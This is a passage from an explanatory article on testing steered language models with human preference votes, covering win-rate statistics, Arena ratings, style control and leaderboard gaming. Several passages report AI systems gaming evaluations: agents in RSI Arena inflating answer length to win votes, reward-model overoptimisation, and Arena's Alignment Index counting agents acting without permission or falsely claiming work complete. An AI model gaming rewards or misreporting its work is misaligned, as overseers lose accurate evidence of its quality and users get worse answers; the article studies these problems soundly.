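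The developer still has to decide who the writing is for. Experts seem most useful for finding faults that other readers notice only vaguely, and their edits show the model what to do instead. If the product is for general readers, those readers should have the final say on whether the edited version is better.

### Keeping some variety

Improving individual paragraphs doesn't make a collection more varied. In *StoryScope*, a program could still separate AI stories from human ones after edits to their style, with a score of 93.9%, because the edits hadn't changed the plots. Neither expert nor lay raters can fix this by voting on one pair at a time. If a developer always shows the model the revision that best corrects a fixed list of faults, the model may just replace its old habits with new ones.

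A developer can reward variety directly. Suppose the model writes four stories for one prompt. Three end in a reconciliation, have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and score 1.0 for quality. The fourth has a similarity of 0.3 to the rest and scores 0.8. If each story also gets a bonus of 1 minus its average similarity to the others, the first three total 1.3 each and the fourth 1.5, so training makes the unusual story more probable. The developer also needs to set a minimum quality score, because gibberish is unlike everything else and would earn a large bonus. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to tie different kinds of answer to special tokens in the prompt. Software could then change the token each time to get a different kind of answer.

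Asking an existing model for several answers at once takes fewer resources. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of the same name, which asks for, say, five jokes about coffee together with the probability of each. The reasoning is that the most likely single joke is always the same, whereas the most likely list of five is varied. The table compares this method with asking for one text at a time and with asking for five without probabilities. The percentages are a computed measure of diversity, and the figures in brackets are people's ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

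| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% (1.90) | 18.3% (2.07) | 21.9% (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2% (2.74) | 29.6% (2.76) | 34.7% (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0% (1.83) | 58.8% (2.93) | 62.5% (3.01) |

Asking for five texts without probabilities achieved between 59% and 89% of the full gain on the computed measure. People's ratings showed a similar result for jokes, but for stories nearly all of the improvement came from adding the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a request with probabilities did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse, but it measured how many valid answers a model could list rather than how varied its stories were. A language model acting as judge gave somewhat lower marks to texts from the smaller models when they had to write five at once.

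These results suggest that steering leaves much of a model's range intact and mainly changes what it writes first. Schaeffer and colleagues reach a similar view because they found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Training for variety still has an advantage, since it gives users varied answers without their having to know what to ask for.

Some readers may not want variety. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined over 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that more than a third involved fiction. Some heavy users asked for versions of the same story again and again. Offering several different stories suits these readers too, because they can pick the familiar one, but only if they make the choice themselves. If a reward model trained on everyone's votes scores the stories first and passes on only the top one, readers will again get the kind of story that most voters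 prefer.

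## Testing the steered model with new votes

After steering a model towards clearer explanations, warmer replies or more varied stories, a developer still has to find out whether people like the result. The reward model's scores aren't reliable evidence, because training has pushed them up. If the reward model adds half a point for every 100 words and the steered model writes 200 words more than the original, the reward model predicts a 73% win rate for the steered model, even if readers don't value the extra words. To find this mistake, the developer needs judgements that weren't used in training.

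### How to set up the test

In the usual test, raters choose between answers from the steered model and answers from the model it would replace. The raters should be people whose votes were not used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues brought in such raters to test InstructGPT. The prompts should also be new, preferably recent requests from real users, and the developer should discard any that closely resemble training prompts.

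Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, since they may favour a name they trust. Hiding the names isn't always enough. On Arena, the public voting site, some users ask the models who they are. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that removes these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. The software should also randomise which answer comes first. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, and had to correct for a tendency to favour the answer on the left.

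To exclude careless votes, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a vote in *RSI Arena* only if the person had had time to read both answers. This and their other checks left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. They also included pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. The people who passed were paying attention, but they may not have been able to spot factual errors such as a wrong date.

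People other than the raters, who have sources to hand and haven't seen the votes, should separately check a sample of both models' answers for errors. A few days later, the developer can show some raters the same pairs again and ask users whether the advice worked, since answers that appealed at first may no longer do so.

### How many votes are enough

If the new model wins a share *p* of *n* independent votes, the approximate 95% margin of error is

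1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose the new model wins 54% of votes against the old one. With 400 votes, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/400), or about 5 percentage points. The true win rate could plausibly be from 49% to 59%, so the new model may be no better than the old one. With 2,500 votes, the margin is about 2 points, and the range of 52% to 56% excludes 50%. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. If the true win rate is 54%, a developer needs about 1,200 votes for an 80% chance of a result clearly above 50%.

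Votes from the same person tend to resemble each other, which widens the margin of error. If 250 raters each cast ten votes, and any two votes from one rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,500 votes carry about as much information as 1,300 independent ones, and the margin is 2.7 points. Fixing the number of votes in advance also helps. A developer who checks the result after every 80 of 400 votes, and stops as soon as the margin excludes 50%, will wrongly find a difference between two equally good models about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

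A test large enough to measure the win rate can be too small to detect a change in accuracy. If checkers find errors in 6% of 400 answers from the old model and 9% of 400 from the new one, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points. The 3-point rise, a 50% increase in the error rate, could therefore still be chance.

The developer also has to decide how to treat ties. If 27 of 100 raters choose the new model, 23 choose the old one and 50 call a tie, the new model's win rate is 54% without the ties and 52% if each tie counts as half a win. Huang and colleagues also gave each model half a win when the voter chose "both are bad", as many rankings do. Two bad answers then count the same as two good ones, so those votes are worth reporting separately.

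### From votes to a ranking

A win rate is enough to compare two models. Arena ranks hundreds, most of which have met only some of the others, so it uses the Bradley–Terry model with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. (The site was formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.) If β is a model's fitted score, its published rating is typically

1000 + 400 × β/ln 10.

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gap of 100 means the higher-rated model should win 64% of the time. A 54% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 28 points. With 400 votes, the uncertainty range for that gap runs from about −6 to +62, which can span many ranks when scores are close. Prolific groups the models in its ranking into statistical tiers for this reason.

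A rating also averages over whatever prompts people happened to submit. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, and models ranked differently on different kinds of prompt. People asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" 205 times. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner in 79% of these, compared with about 73% of all votes. Some voters may have preferred the friendlier greeting, but it seems unlikely that people see more difference between two greetings than between two answers to a real question.

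Arena has partly addressed this. It caps the number of copies of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. It also gives less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. But people still choose whether to vote and what to ask, so a company that makes a cooking assistant should trust 400 votes from its own users on recipes more than Arena's votes.

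### Adding presentation to the formula

Style control extends the Bradley–Terry formula with measurements of how the two answers look:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …).

Each Δ is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, usually measured in standard deviations. Each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The software fits the β and γ values together, which is possible because the same model writes long answers to some prompts and short ones to others. It then ranks the models by β alone.

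Suppose a model wins 54% of its votes against equally rated rivals, and its answers usually have one standard deviation more bold text than theirs. Its log-odds advantage is 0.16. If γ for bold text is 0.10, the adjusted advantage is 0.06, or a win rate of just over 51%. Huang and colleagues report that Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. In August 2025 Arena went back to the ordinary formula for answers based on web searches because style seemed to matter differently for them.

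The most detailed test of such adjustments comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner and ranked 116 models. They measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. To measure vocabulary, they slid a 50-token window along each answer and averaged the share of distinct words inside it, so that long answers would not score lower just for their length.

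The full analysis used the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and answers with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds. Between otherwise equal answers, these odds correspond to win rates of 52.6% and 53.9%. A modest difference in vocabulary is therefore associated with a win rate of about 54%, which takes over a thousand votes to establish.

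The estimates depend heavily on which other variables the formula includes. Without a separate score for each model, the figures were 29.1% for bold text and 32.3% for vocabulary, largely because popular models tend to write that way. When Zilinskas and colleagues kept the model scores but included only formatting features, the figure for bold text was about 20%. Longer answers also have more bold text and more lists, and no formula can cleanly separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together.

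### Bias or quality

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, which uses a simpler adjustment, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. People who expect GPT-5.3 to be the stronger model will find the new order more sensible, but their expectation doesn't show that the order is more accurate.

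Zilinskas and colleagues tested the rankings against benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that don't rely on the arena's votes. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38. Still, a correction that removed only bias should have moved the ranking towards the benchmarks, and there is no sign that this one did.

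This is probably because presentation and substance overlap. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and an answer may be longer because it covers the whole question. If complete answers win votes, the fitted weight on length includes some of the value of completeness, and the adjustment removes that value from the score of any model that is regularly thorough. The adjustment also doesn't correct for qualities nobody measured, such as flattery or a confident tone.

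The right weight on style probably varies with the setting too. In the Compar:IA votes, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single exchange but only 3.1% after several, while the figures for vocabulary were 16.2% and 13.7%. Perhaps bold text helps most when voters have little else to judge by. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, which recruited its participants, the more verbose answer had 4% lower odds of winning per standard deviation, and the more flattering one had 12% higher odds, after adjusting for each model's overall strength. A language model scored both features, and its verbosity scores may reflect padding more than length.

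Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right. A large gap between them is a reason to investigate, and a developer can do so fairly cheaply by showing one group of raters the answers as written, showing another group the same words without the formatting, and comparing the win rates. If the win rates are the same, the formatting wasn't why the answers won.

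### Where votes and benchmarks agree

RSI Arena is a small but unusually clean comparison of votes with benchmarks. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same unfinished NVIDIA model and six days to train it into an assistant. They ran the ten resulting models on 20 benchmarks and had visitors to a conference and a website vote on them without knowing the models' names. NVIDIA's own assistant was included as a reference. The first round of ratings used 795 votes, about 145 for each of the eleven models, so most individual ratings are rough.

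The researchers summarised the benchmarks by calculating how much of the gap between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's assistant each model had closed. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Individual benchmarks varied widely.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat, judged by a language model | 0.95 |
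| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat prompts, judged by a language model | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With only ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance, so the mathematics results don't show a negative relation. The figure of 0.95 is probably too high because it is the highest of many. In a second round of voting, it was 0.79.

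A language model that judges chat answers may agree with people partly because it shares their weaknesses. The longer answer won 72% of the clear votes in RSI Arena, and language models are also known to favour longer answers. A developer who uses such a judge to save money might want to remove this preference, but Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that removing a preference people share can make the judge agree with them less.

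Some disagreements between votes and benchmarks have simple explanations. The model with the best AIME score ranked eighth of ten with voters. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and in 8.6% of its arena answers the reasoning used up the space allowed, so the site had to force a final reply. This made the model annoying to use. Another model scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond mainly because it left out the required last line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers, so the score may understate its ability in science.

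In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. New voters then judged the new models. Ratings from two arenas aren't directly comparable, so Huang and colleagues measured each model's distance from NVIDIA's assistant, which was in both and hadn't changed. After style control, eight of the ten models closed some of that distance, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Changes in the human ratings weren't clearly related to changes on the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19).

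The result is promising, but the evidence that the votes caused the gains is weak. The agents also had extra time and computing power, and there was no comparison group without the votes. All ten comparisons depend on the same reference model, NVIDIA's assistant, so a little bad luck for it in the second round would have been enough to make every other model look better. The median answer from the model that gained most grew from 61 tokens to 508, and one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. Another model gained 68 points with voters, and a developer who looked only at the votes would have released it, even though its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a 100-point scale.

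### Picking the luckiest variant

A public ranking gives companies a reason to prepare for the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had 27 unnamed models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many variants in private and publish only the best one's score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and they disclose this.

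They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names to see how much luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose which result to publish will choose the one that noise has raised.

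Singh and colleagues' simulation is poor evidence for the size of the effect, because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the gain depends entirely on how widely the researchers let the simulated scores vary. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

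A rough calculation supports Arena here. In close contests, a rating based on 3,000 votes is typically off by about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 times that, or 14 points. With 1,000 votes per variant, the highest error would average about 25 points. Fresh votes on the published model then gradually erase this advantage, because their errors are independent of the earlier ones.

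But more votes won't remove an advantage that comes from fitting the model to Arena's voters. Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, but the variant found this way is the best for Arena's visitors, who may want something different from the company's customers. Frequent testing also gives companies data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement elsewhere. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain with human voters could be quite different.

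Singh and colleagues also disagree with Arena about fairness. Arena says that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, but those labs may have had fewer models to test.

### The two Mavericks

Fitting a model to the voters can raise its score, as Llama 4 Maverick shows. In April 2025 a Meta executive announced that "an experimental chat version" of the model had scored 1417 on LMArena, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. It ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, when the public version came out, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one they had voted for.

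The site's operators then said, in a statement Willison also quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that they added the ordinary version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Score gaps in that part of the table were often small, so the 30-place difference was less serious than it sounds. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

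The votes accurately showed that people on the site preferred the experimental version, but they weren't evidence about the model that everyone else could download. A developer can make the same mistake by accident, for example by testing a model with one set of standing instructions and releasing it with another.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

By late October 2026, Arena had dealt with some of these complaints. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. If a company tested the model anonymously before release, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. An earlier version, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, used a special mark only when a company tested more than ten variants in parallel. A company that wants a ranking before the public release must confirm in writing that the two models are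 identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

Companies may still privately test as many variants at once as the site can handle, and may withdraw a variant before it has enough votes. Arena gives the results to the company but doesn't publish them. Singh and colleagues wanted every score made public and a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time. Without these changes, a reader can't tell whether a score comes from the company's only attempt or the best of thirty, although the preliminary label should keep a lucky score from lasting long.

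Arena has also begun to measure things that votes miss. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index for models that carry out tasks, which measures failures such as acting without permission or claiming that unfinished work is complete. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* reproduces a November update saying that language models from several companies now read each sampled session in full, whereas the earlier method relied on users to object. Measured failure rates generally went up, so users had evidently been satisfied with some unfinished work.

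### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises but the human win rate doesn't | Overoptimisation | Compare earlier saved copies of the model using new votes |
| The model wins on familiar prompts and loses on recent ones | Training has fitted the test prompts | Collect new requests from real users |
| The longer or more heavily formatted answer nearly always wins | Presentation may be winning the votes, or the longer answers may be more complete | Strip the formatting from the same answers and ask new raters |
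| Style control moves the model many places | The rank depends on presentation, for good or bad reasons | Publish both rankings and read a sample of the answers |
| The win rate rises and factual accuracy falls | Raters miss the errors or don't mind them | Show raters the errors and ask them to choose again |
| The published score is the best of many variants | Some of the lead is luck | Collect new votes on the chosen variant alone |
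| The tested model and the released model behave differently | The votes concern another model or other standing instructions | Repeat the test on the exact version that users will get |
| Human ratings rise while benchmark scores stay flat or fall | A change of style, an improvement the benchmarks don't cover, or answers in the wrong format | Look for format failures, then run separate accuracy and safety tests |
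| Many voters choose "both are bad" | The winner is only the less poor of two answers | Ask whether each answer is good enough to use |
| Raters change their minds within days | Weak preferences, or appeal that wears off | Repeat some pairs and ask users later whether the answer helped |
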